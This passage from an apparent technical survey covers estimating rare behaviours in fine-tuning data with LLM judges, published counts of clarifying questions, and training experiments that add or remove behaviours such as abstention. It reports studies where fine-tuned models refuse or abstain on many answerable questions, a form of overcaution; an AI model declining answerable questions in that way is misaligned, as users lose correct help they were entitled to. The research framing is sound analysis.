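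Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. With true rate $\pi$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of responses that the judge flags is, on average,

$$f = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

In the example, $f = 0.01079$, $s = 0.80$ and $c = 0.99$:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{0.01079 + 0.99 - 1}{0.80 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00079}{0.79} = 0.001$$

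which recovers the true 0.1%.

It does so only because we gave it the exact error rates. If the developer had put the false-positive rate at 0.9%, the same 108 flags would have produced an estimate of 0.23%, and at 1.1% the estimate would have been −0.03%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate goes negative whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate, which can happen by chance when the behaviour is rare.

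The developer has to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. With 200 labelled occurrences and 200 labelled non-occurrences, the margin of error in this example would be roughly plus or minus 1.8 percentage points, far too wide to measure a rate of 0.1%. Nearly all of that margin comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 hand-labelled non-occurrences. Kim and Kim checked one of their judges on 60 compliant responses and 60 refusals, which is a reasonable test when both are common. But a judge could get all 60 negatives right and still have a false-positive rate of nearly 5%, by the zero-count bound.

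Reading the 108 flagged responses is far less work. Discarding the false positives leaves 8 confirmed questions, and dividing 8 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimate of 10. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as detectors of misbehaviour and found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms. When people review the flagged responses, a judge that flags too much is preferable for counting a rare behaviour, because reviewers can discard false alarms but never see what the judge misses.

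The correction is more useful for common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to 65,704 pairs of review comments, after measuring a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. The correction is accurate only if these error rates hold for all the pairs, including pairs of human comments, which the labelled set did not contain. Similarly, error rates measured on laptop requests may not hold for tutoring sessions in the same SFT set.

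No correction helps when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then returns zero or less whatever the true rate is. It would have done so even for the 100 conversations with 23 defects. The developer can still calculate an upper bound if the judge's sensitivity is known. If the judge flags none of 1,000 responses, the flagged rate is below 0.3%, so with a sensitivity of 0.80 the true rate is below 0.3%/0.80, or about 0.37%. With a sensitivity of 0.20, the bound rises to 1.5%. Measuring sensitivity requires real occurrences, which the dataset seems to lack, so the developer has to write some or take them from another dataset. Questions written for the purpose are probably easier to recognise than natural ones, so the true bound may be higher.

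### Clusters and near-duplicates

All the sampling bounds assume independent draws. Gold responses often are not independent, because one contractor may have written hundreds of them and responses within a conversation tend to resemble each other.

If half of a company's contractors never ask clarifying questions and the other half ask them for 40% of vague requests, the average rate is 20%. Ten responses to vague requests, each by a different contractor, would have about an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of containing no clarifying questions. If one contractor wrote all ten, the chance would be about 50%, because that contractor may be one who never asks. Zhao proves more generally, for language learners, that when rates differ between contexts, a run of absences in one context is weaker evidence than the same number spread over several.

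A cautious developer can therefore use the number of independent sources as $n$ in the bound. If 1,000 responses come from 100 transcripts, and the responses within each transcript all behave alike, $n$ is 100 and the bound is 3%. If all the responses were independent, the bound would be 0.3%. The right value is somewhere between the two. For counts above zero, a cluster bootstrap works better. The review-comment study used one, repeatedly redrawing whole papers instead of single pairs and recalculating the rate each time. This doesn't work for a count of zero, because every redrawn sample also has a count of zero.

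Near-duplicates can make the effective sample much smaller than the number of requests sampled. If 800 of 1,000 requests are small variations on one template, with similar replies, those 800 provide about as much evidence about the source's habits as a single request. The effective sample is then about 201, and the upper bound on the behaviour's rate rises from 0.3% to 1.5%. Duplicates can also make the behaviour seem more common in the source than it is, since 50 clarifying questions might be one question copied 50 times. A developer who wants to predict the effect of training should still count every copy, because each one contributes to the loss.

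### From the count to a diagnosis

Checking for a missing setting first makes sense because metadata often show whether the transcripts include tools or more than one exchange. The remaining rows of the table apply when the setting is present and the developer has checked the judge by hand.

| Result of the count | Diagnosis | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| No transcripts in the test's setting | Missing setting | Run the test in a setting that the data do cover and compare the rates |
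| No occasions in a large sample | Missing occasion | Search the full set for vague requests, then measure the asking rate before and after SFT |
| Fewer than about 100 occasions, no occurrences | Undecided, since the bound on the rate is still 3% or more | Label more prompts |
| Hundreds of independent occasions, no occurrences | Missing response | Plant some questions to test the pipeline, then measure the asking rate before and after SFT |
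| Many occasions, few occurrences | Partly missing response | See whether the occurrences come from one contractor, source model or template |
| Many occurrences where there was no occasion | Overuse in the gold data, or too narrow a definition of an occasion | Relabel those prompts by hand, then test the model on complete requests |
| Occurrences at most occasions | No gap of these three kinds | Examine any training after SFT, and the evaluation's own prompts and judge |

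## What dataset counts show about clarifying questions

Published counts of clarifying questions are rougher than the previous section's procedure would give, and most leave out the number of occasions for asking one. *Grounding Gaps* (2023) is still a good place to start. The models it tests are long out of date, but it measures how often they ask clarifying questions and also searches the kind of data such models learn from.

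### People and GPT-3.5 in the same conversations

Shaikh and colleagues counted three acts that people use to establish that they understand each other: clarifications and follow-ups, both defined in the previous section, and acknowledgments, such as "I see". They counted a message as an acknowledgment only if it did nothing else.

The researchers sampled 100 conversations from each of three English-language collections, which covered emotional support, one-to-one English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point, told it which role to play, and had it write the next message. In one lesson, a student mentioned being the leader of the class. The teacher asked whether that was like a head girl, while GPT-3.5 replied that leading a class is a big responsibility.

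GPT-4 labelled both sets of messages. The people and GPT-3.5 responded to the same conversations, so a difference between their rates can't come from one having more occasions for an act than the other. The table gives the share of messages containing each act, first for people and then for GPT-3.5.

| Act | Emotional support | English lessons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 3.05% / 0.0% | 3.77% / 0.57% | 0.28% / 0.0% |
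| Follow-up | 27.87% / 10.78% | 12.04% / 11.56% | 8.18% / 1.66% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% / 1.05% | 16.59% / 5.68% | 6.11% / 1.8% |

GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the emotional support conversations, and the paper's bootstrap gives that zero rate a margin of error of ±0.0, which is too narrow. The smallest non-zero rate for any model in this test, 0.12%, would be one clarification in roughly 850 messages. With that sample size, the $3/n$ rule puts the upper bound for GPT-3.5 at about 0.35%, still far below the human rate of 3.05% (±1.2 points). In the persuasion conversations, people hardly ever asked for clarification either, so there is little difference to explain.

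GPT-4's labels were least reliable for clarifications. Its average F1 on them rose from 0.40 with no examples in the prompt to 0.85 with examples. The test set contained only 32 clarifications, of which 25 came from English lessons, five from emotional support and two from persuasion. The average weights the three collections equally, so about three quarters of the improvement comes from persuasion, where F1 rose from 0 to 1. In emotional support, the setting for the rest of the study's experiments, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.75.

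### Questions in two training datasets

To look for a cause, Shaikh and colleagues searched two public datasets for assistant responses containing a question of any kind. In UltraChat, an SFT dataset, 11.83% of samples had at least one. UltraFeedback is a preference dataset, which records which responses to a prompt are better or worse. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones.

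The UltraChat figure is a rough guide to how often the gold responses ask for clarification, because it also counts questions such as "Anything else I can help with?" and lines of dialogue in a story. A sample can contain several responses, so the rate per response is probably lower than 11.83%. There is no count of vague requests, so we can't calculate how often they led to a clarifying question. UltraChat is also synthetic, with conversations written by language models. Simulated users may state their needs more fully than real ones, in which case clarifying questions would be rare partly because there was less to clarify. The figure is more useful as an upper limit, since at most 11.83% of the samples can contain a clarifying question, apart from requests phrased without a question, such as "Tell me your budget".

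The UltraFeedback comparison doesn't establish that the questions made responses lose, since a weak response might contain a pointless question and lose for some other reason. But preference training makes the features of losing responses less likely regardless of why they lost, so training on these pairs should discourage questions somewhat.

The team then fine-tuned the open model Mistral 7B for three passes over a filtered version of UltraChat. Next they trained it for three passes over UltraFeedback using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely relative to dispreferred ones. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and tested each one on the emotional-support conversations.

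The paper calculates Cohen's kappa between each version of the model and the human supporter to measure whether the two used an act at the same points. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but declined for all three acts during DPO, when the correlation between training steps and agreement on clarifications was −0.78. The paper concludes that SFT does not improve this kind of behaviour and that preference optimisation erodes it.

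For clarifications, the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The final SFT model asked for clarification in 0.47% of its messages and the DPO model in 0.93%, which would be about four and eight messages. The rate did not fall, but there are too few cases to conclude that it rose. Kappa was 0.12 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO, with margins of error larger than the values themselves. The evidence is better for follow-ups, whose rate dropped from 20.03% to 15.99%.

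The appendix has a comparison that is more relevant to suppression, because it includes a model before fine-tuning. Llama 7B, an older model from Meta, asked for clarification in 3.01% of its messages before fine-tuning, almost exactly the human rate, and in 2.24% after SFT. Adding DPO brought the rate to 2.11%, while adding PPO, a reinforcement learning method, brought it to 2.58%. Suppression predicts a drop after SFT, but this drop is from about 26 clarifications to 19, which could easily be due to chance. These versions of Llama also learned from different datasets, so the UltraChat count can't explain their behaviour.

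Neither experiment is a good test of suppression. UltraChat may contain very little that resembles a therapist talking to a distressed person, in which case it lacks the whole setting rather than just the response.

### Logs of real conversations

*Navigating Rifts*, by a different team led by Shaikh, studies real conversations, 55,344 from WildChat (one per user) and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compares these with 490 from MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. The team used GPT-4o-mini to label the messages.

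The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and their users did so in 6%. The paper's headline finding, that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, comes from these two figures. But users have different reasons to clarify, such as a confusing answer. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ are a closer comparison, and they also asked for clarification in 2% of turns.

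The larger difference is in follow-ups. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots did, whereas MultiWOZ users asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. This matters more for the running example than the clarification figures do, because the budget question is probably a follow-up. Instead of asking follow-ups, the chatbots tended to give more than the user had asked for. GPT-4o-mini labelled 45% of the chatbots' turns as doing this, compared with 5% of the human assistants' turns. Offering three laptops at three prices is a mild example. Giving extra information doesn't seem to replace follow-ups well, since users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants. However, Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks also differ, which makes direct comparison difficult.

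The 2% figure is the closest thing here to a count of clarifying questions in natural gold data, since developers fine-tune models on WildChat. It has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 0.67 on clarifications comes from a hand-labelled test set with only seven of them, and a false-positive rate of just 1% would account for about half of the clarifications it found. Second, the figure is a share of all turns, including those that didn't call for a question. If half of the turns did, in line with Zhang, Bao and colleagues' finding that over half of the requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, the chatbots would have asked on about 4% of those occasions. A model fine-tuned on the logs should then ask at about the same rate.

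The team also tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on WildChat prompts chosen with its forecasting model. On average, the models asked for clarification on 2% of the prompts that led users to correct the chatbot and 3% of those that led users to seek clarification themselves. Some of these prompts don't call for a question, though. One is a request to predict a football match, where the difficulty is presumably a lack of current information.

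### How often more recent models ask

VagueBench, a November 2026 benchmark from Zhang, Bao and colleagues, has the most recent measurements of this kind, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already released newer models than the ones it covers. One of its two sets of vague requests hides the user's goal, and the other also hides most of the details. GPT-5.4 asked a question before answering on 1.6% of requests in the first set and 10.8% in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 8.8% and 8.4%. The other five models stayed below 4% on both sets, and larger models did not consistently ask more than smaller ones. The instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also answered most ambiguous questions directly.

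Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question on 1.6% of requests in the first set and 2.0% in the second. Two graduate students judged 50 requests from each set and found that at least 96% needed a question. However, they saw each vague request next to the complete one, so they knew what was missing. In Madureira and Schlangen's pilot, where annotators saw only the conversation so far, the lowest share was 36%. The 96% figure is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many of these requests need a question, but even 36% would be far above the model's rate of about 2%.

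Some models rarely ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten somewhat older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When the models had to answer the questions, they asked for clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most did much better when they had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked about only 0.5% of them.

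The title overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B gave that label to 69.7% of the ambiguous questions and 68.2% of the clear ones, so it could hardly distinguish them. GPT-4.1 did better, at 75.5% and 51.8%. If these models asked for clarification whenever they judged a question ambiguous, they would interrupt users on more than half of the clear questions. GPT-4o can still distinguish the two kinds of question to some extent, but it asks for clarification at nearly the same rate for both.

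Su and Cardie also found that adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made eight of the ten models ask clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages supplied facts but didn't indicate which question the user had in mind.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results. It tested 25 models on 500 requests for advice, and a judge scored each response. A response starts with 10 points and loses all of them if it asks no clarifying question. It loses 4 if the question doesn't address the most important missing information, 3 if the question is confusing, and 2 if it doesn't explain why the information is necessary. The table shows some of the average scores as percentages of the maximum.

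| Model | Release | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 35.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 77.9 |

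These scores limit what the rate of asking can be, though they don't measure it directly. A response gets 0 if it asks nothing and between 1 and 10 if it asks, so the rate of asking is between one and ten times the score. By the judge's labels, GPT-5 asked on at least 77.9% of these requests and GPT-4o on at most 4%, so GPT-5 did ask more often on them.

GPT-5 asked often here, while GPT-5.4 asked on at most 10.8% of the requests in VagueBench. They are different versions, but the test prompts probably explain much of the gap. Sturgeon and colleagues had a model write requests in which the missing information was "extremely obvious" and the user wanted one recommendation, not a list. In one example, a traveller asks where to eat authentic local food but never names the city, so any answer would be a guess. VagueBench's vaguest requests include "Palo Alto Japanese food", and a list of restaurants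 is a reasonable reply to that.

The definition of asking can have a similarly large effect. *Generation Space Size* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 871 prompts and counted a prompt if any of the ten contained a clarifying question. By that measure, Qwen3-8B asked on 382 prompts, or 44%. In VagueBench, which labels one response per request, the same model asked on at most 1.6%. The prompts differ, but the definition alone could account for much of the gap, since a model that asked in 5.6% of its responses to every prompt would ask at least once in ten responses on about 44% of prompts.

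Asking clarifying questions more often isn't always better, even when the questions are sensible. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or didn't ask clarifying questions. The questions made people more satisfied and more likely to feel understood, but those people also spent less time checking the assistant's responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with errors.

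### Whether the counts explain the rates

Questions are scarce in UltraChat and in the chatbot logs, and most models seldom ask them. In the Mistral experiment, questions were less common in the preferred responses, and the model asked fewer follow-ups after training on those preferences. These findings are at least consistent with the idea that gold data with few questions produce models that rarely ask them.

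The evidence would be stronger if some of the datasets had many questions and the models trained on them asked more. Nearly all the counts here are low, so we can't make that comparison. The developers of the models that do ask often haven't made their training data public. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and one scored 35.3 on clarifying questions while the other scored 4.3. Anthropic's two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart, scored 1.1 and 66.9. Something about the training presumably changed, but we can't tell from the scores whether it was the SFT data, the preference data or the reinforcement learning.

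OpenAI's models wrote the responses in the WildChat logs, so the 2% is both a count of questions in gold data and a measurement of how those models behave. It can help explain why a later model that imitates the logs rarely asks questions, but not why OpenAI's models rarely asked them.

A model may seldom ask clarifying questions because of its preference training, even if its SFT data were full of good ones. This can happen when the preference data favour complete answers, and counting questions only in the SFT data would then miss the cause. Later training can also make a model ask more questions, and may be why GPT-5 asked so often.

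When Zhang, Bao and colleagues added an instruction encouraging questions, Qwen3.5-27B went from asking on 2.0% of the vaguest requests to 47.2%. They conclude that the pretrained model already had the ability and that later training had suppressed it. The result shows that the model can ask, but a model that rarely asked even before the later training might respond to the instruction in the same way. The instruction also raised asking on complete requests from 1.6% to 42.8%, so it made the model ask more without making it much better at choosing when. Shaikh and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when their instruction raised follow-ups from 10.76% of messages to 42.32%, well above the human rate, with only a small improvement in agreement with people.

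The second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on clarifying questions after almost any addition to the request, even an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 and found that clarification scores were 12.9 points higher on average with an instruction to support the user's autonomy than with one to be direct and avoid follow-up questions. If a developer measures a low rate of clarifying questions under a system prompt that calls for direct answers, the low rate may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the gold data.

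To separate these causes, a developer would have to fine-tune copies of one model on the same prompts, change only how many of the gold responses contain a clarifying question, and test every copy with the same instructions and judge.

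## Training experiments that add or leave out a behaviour

Researchers have run similar experiments on other behaviours, mainly admitting ignorance. They change the gold responses, retrain the same model, and measure how the behaviour changes.

### Adding "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that training a model only on correct answers teaches it to guess. To test a remedy, they put each training question to the pretrained model and compared its answer with the gold one. They added "I am sure" to the gold response if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. In a variant, they replaced the gold answers to the questions the model had got wrong with expressions such as "It is impossible to know". For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same questions with the original answers, so only the responses differed.

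They then asked questions that have no answer. One set, FalseQA, has 2,365 questions that contradict common sense, such as why mice can catch cats. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model refused to answer.

| Model | Before SFT | Original answers | "Unsure" added | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 87.3 | 98.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 8.9 | 18.4 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
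| LLaMA-13B | 24.1 | 6.0 | 95.9 | 99.1 |

The results were similar on two other sets of unanswerable questions. Refusal rates were between 87% and 99% with "unsure" added, and between 1% and 35% with the original answers.

"Refusal" means something different in the "Unsure" column. That model answers first and is then asked whether it is sure, with its reply already started as "I am". The models in the first two columns had to refuse without this follow-up question, although their instructions allowed them to refuse. The variant that replaced answers is closer to what a user would call admitting ignorance.

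The unanswerable questions also can't show whether a model refuses too often, but the paper reports results on answerable questions too. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the LLaMA-13B trained on replaced answers attempted only 44% of the test questions and got 87% of those right, or about 38% of the whole test. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 67% right. Refusing therefore prevented many errors but also many correct answers.

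These refusal rates can be used to check the earlier prediction that a model shows a behaviour about as often as its gold data do. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B got about 58% of the ParaRel test questions wrong. The training questions came from the same source, so roughly 58% of their gold responses would have been refusals. After training, the model refused 56% of the test questions, close to the prediction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, OpenLLaMA-3B got about 79% of the questions wrong before training and refused 94% afterwards. A model would overshoot in this way if it couldn't distinguish the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and always gave its most likely response.

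### Adding a missing setting

*LIMA* trained a model on 1,000 single exchanges, and the model did badly in longer conversations. The researchers then added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the training data, writing ten themselves and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They retrained from the same pretrained model and held ten live conversations with each version, using the same starting prompts. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of responses rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

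The second model was retrained from the same starting point as the first, so extra training on top of the first model can't explain the difference. But the test is small, and live conversations diverge after the first reply, so the two models did not face identical turns. The experiment also had no version trained with 30 more single exchanges, though those seem unlikely to have helped as much.

The thirty dialogues also contained good replies. The pretrained model had presumably seen plenty of conversation, so it may have needed only a few examples to converse as an assistant.

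### Rewriting responses and reweighting them

A developer who finds a gap can rewrite some responses, but it would be easier to delete the examples that discourage the behaviour or give more weight to those that encourage it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the same examples.

They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example $z$ and a measure of behaviour $f$, the estimate is

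$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The gradient on the right points in the direction that raises the example's loss, so training on the example moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient on the left points in the direction that strengthens the behaviour. $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Like the factor $\kappa$ in Ren's analysis, the score compares gradients, but it also accounts for the rest of the training data through $H$.

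The behaviour here was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. Luo and colleagues measured $f$ as the average log-probability of abstaining on 300 questions outside the training data. They ranked 64,000 SFT examples and took 1,600 (2.5%) from each end. They call the top group "helpful" and the bottom group "harmful", referring only to the predicted effect on abstention. In one "harmful" example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the gold response compares them instead of abstaining.

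For each group, the team retrained the model from the start after deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with either abstentions or statements of willingness to comply. They kept the other examples, the training settings and the order of the data the same. They also applied each change to random examples, to separate the effect of the change itself from the effect of which examples were changed.

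The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the team rewrote responses as abstentions.

| Model | No change | Random | "Helpful" | "Harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Replacing the responses with compliant ones lowered abstention in all four models. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight further or selecting more examples didn't make these effects reliable, but replacing more responses generally produced a larger change.

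In the two-option model from the theory section, if each example has a weight $w_i$, the best-fitting probability of asking a question is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{ask}} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If no gold response asks a clarifying question, the weighted share of responses that ask is zero for any choice of weights. A developer with 1,000 vague laptop requests, none answered with a question, could delete 100 examples or double the weight of any 100, and the rate of asking that best fits the data would still be zero. Rewriting 100 of the 1,000 responses as questions would raise that rate to 10%.

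This can't be the full explanation of Luo and colleagues' results, because their data already contained some abstentions. One of the "helpful" examples is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the gold response is to decline. Doubling the weight of such examples should have raised abstention at least a little. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change to a trained model, and may be a poor guide to the effect of full retraining.

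Some of the extra abstentions were wrong. In OLMo2-7B, rewriting the "harmful" group raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 16 points, but overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The model must have wrongly declined about one answerable question for every additional unanswerable one it rightly declined. This is still better than abstaining at random, because only about a third of the questions the original model attempted were unanswerable, by a rough calculation from the averages.

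The rewritten responses came from a pool of 80 stock abstentions that could follow almost any question, which makes them easy to learn but not very useful to users. They also did little for underspecified questions, where the selected examples often had less effect than random ones. A developer who wants a model to ask clarifying questions would need to write questions suited to each prompt.

### Teaching a model to ask

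Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask suitable questions. They had 4,680 complete requests for training, in addition to the 250 in their test. They made vague versions of requests by deleting details, so they knew exactly what each vague version lacked.

GLM-5.1, a strong model that could see the missing details, proposed several questions for each vague request. A simulated user answered, revealing a detail only if the question asked for it. GLM-5.1 then proposed more questions based on what the user had revealed, and repeating this process produced a branching set of possible conversations. The team used the highest-scoring paths through this set for SFT.

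Their other method, DialogGRPO, also learns from the alternatives that were not on the best path. Each question gets a score for the details it obtains immediately and for how well the conversation tends to go afterwards. DialogGRPO then compares the questions available at the same point in the conversation:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Training maximises the log-probability of every question, weighted by $\exp(\hat{A}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. With $\beta = 1$, a question that scores one standard deviation above average has a weight of about 2.7, compared with about 0.37 for a question one standard deviation below.

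| Qwen3.5-27B | Original | SFT | DialogGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked on the vaguest requests | 2.0% | 85.6% | 91.2% |
| Asked when only the goal was vague | 1.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Asked on complete requests | 1.6% | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| Missing details obtained per question, vaguest requests | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

SFT on good examples accounts for most of the improvement. Unlike the prompted model, the trained models mostly asked when something was missing.

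DialogGRPO's objective is a weighted SFT objective, although Zhang, Bao and colleagues call the method offline reinforcement learning. The weighting can make questions more frequent in the model's output because the training data already contain many of them.

The paper attributes the low rate of questions on complete requests to the scoring, which it says teaches the model not to ask where every available question would gain little. The formula doesn't support this explanation, because if all the questions at some point in a conversation score equally badly, each has $\hat{A} = 0$ and a weight of 1, so training still makes them all more likely. SFT doesn't compare questions' scores, and it produced nearly the same low rate. A more likely cause is that the training conversations include points where the model has enough information and answers.

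The comparison uses the same base model and source requests for both methods, but DialogGRPO is trained on many more candidate questions than SFT is. Its advantage could therefore come from the weights or from the additional examples. The experiment also didn't include an SFT model trained to answer the same vague requests directly, although further fine-tuning alone is very unlikely to raise the rate of asking from 2% to 86%. Because the test requests came from the same assistant and the same deletion procedure, we can't tell from the result how far the behaviour generalises.

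### Adding a behaviour before reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small amount of SFT could provide that initial behaviour. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With identical reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

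Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results (verification) and abandoned failing approaches (backtracking) much more often than Llama. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve puzzles using specified behaviours, including these two. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the solutions, which they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama matched Qwen.

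In control experiments, Llama stayed at about 30–35% after fine-tuning on solutions whose reasoning section was either empty or filled with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Familiarity with the puzzles and longer responses are therefore not enough to explain the improvement. In another control, every solution contained the desired behaviours but reached a wrong answer. Llama improved just as much as it did with correct solutions, so it hadn't simply learned the right answers.

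The researchers also tested the change on a larger, more varied body of text. They selected mathematical web pages that did or did not show the behaviours, had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one set or the other. After reinforcement learning, only the version trained on pages with the behaviours matched Qwen's performance. The instructions for rewriting those pages explicitly asked for the behaviours, so the differences between the two sets did not come only from the original pages.

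In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) found a similar effect in models that search the web over many steps. They selected example searches in which the model checked information, weighed the authority of sources, changed its search strategy and corrected errors. After SFT on these examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 22.3 on three benchmarks. It averaged 20.0 after SFT on searches selected for correct answers and 13.9 with no SFT. Among searches that showed all four behaviours, training on those with wrong answers led to a final score of 23.5, and training on those with right answers led to 23.6.

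The SFT sets had the same number of individual steps, which controls for the amount of data. But searches with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those selected for correct answers, so some of the advantage may come from teaching the model to keep searching. Jin and colleagues have no equivalent of the Countdown study's placeholder test.

Reinforcement learning didn't reliably preserve behaviours that had no clear effect on the reward. In the Countdown study, Llama primed with four behaviours used backtracking and verification more but gradually dropped working backwards and setting subgoals. Without priming, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of correcting errors during searches fell from 39.7% to 11.2%. When Jin and colleagues added a direct reward for the behaviours, the rate rose to 86.5%, but the model did worse on the tasks than with the ordinary reward.

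A model taught through SFT to ask clarifying questions could lose the behaviour in the same way if the later reward covers only the first response. But rewarding every question could teach the model to ask useless ones.

### How many examples are enough

A behaviour can also be present in the data and still not appear in the model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) needed many models with known habits so that they could train models to describe their own behaviour. For one group of about 100 models, they made SFT sets of 10,000 examples, of which 6% to 15% showed an odd habit, such as prefacing every statement with a made-up time of day and imaginary weather. Two judges checked that these examples showed the habit, but some of the trained models never showed it in testing.

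So 600 to 1,500 examples were not always enough for a habit to appear in testing. Chance could account for a few of the failures. A model that showed a habit 6% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not showing it in 50 test responses. Always taking the model's most likely response could also hide a habit that has a 10% probability. The training may also have been too brief for some habits. Shenoy and colleagues weren't studying how much training a habit needs, and they don't separate these explanations.

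Other experiments got clear results from smaller shares of the data:

| Experiment | Share of the data | Where the examples went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2.9% | Multi-turn conversations | Failures fell from 36% to 2% of turns |
| Luo and colleagues, random | 2.5% | Any prompt | Abstention rose by 0 to 5 points |
| Luo and colleagues, best selected group | 2.5% | Prompts with high influence | Abstention rose by 14 to 21 points |
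| Shenoy and colleagues | 6–15% | General chat | Some models never showed the habit |

A behaviour's share of the full dataset is a poor guide because the simple model depends on its share of the examples where the occasion for it arises. LIMA's 30 dialogues made up 2.9% of its examples but all of its multi-turn ones. Luo and colleagues' selected examples were concentrated on prompts related to unanswerability. The odd habits in Shenoy and colleagues' data, however, were not tied to any particular occasion, so most examples of ordinary chat taught the model to respond without them.

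If 2% of a dataset's prompts are vague laptop requests, adding a question to every response to them should do more than spreading the same number of questions across unrelated prompts. The comparison behind this prediction mixes very different behaviours and models, and it doesn't give the minimum number of questions needed. A developer could find that number by adding questions to 5%, 20% and 50% of the responses to vague requests, training a model on each version and measuring how often it asks.

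### Leaving a behaviour out

R-Tuning also compares refusal rates before and after fine-tuning on the original answers, which leave refusal out. This fine-tuning lowered refusal on all three sets of unanswerable questions in OpenLLaMA-3B and LLaMA-13B. In LLaMA-7B, refusal rose on all three, including from 8.9% to 18.4% on FalseQA and from 2.0% to 20.6% on questions about invented things.

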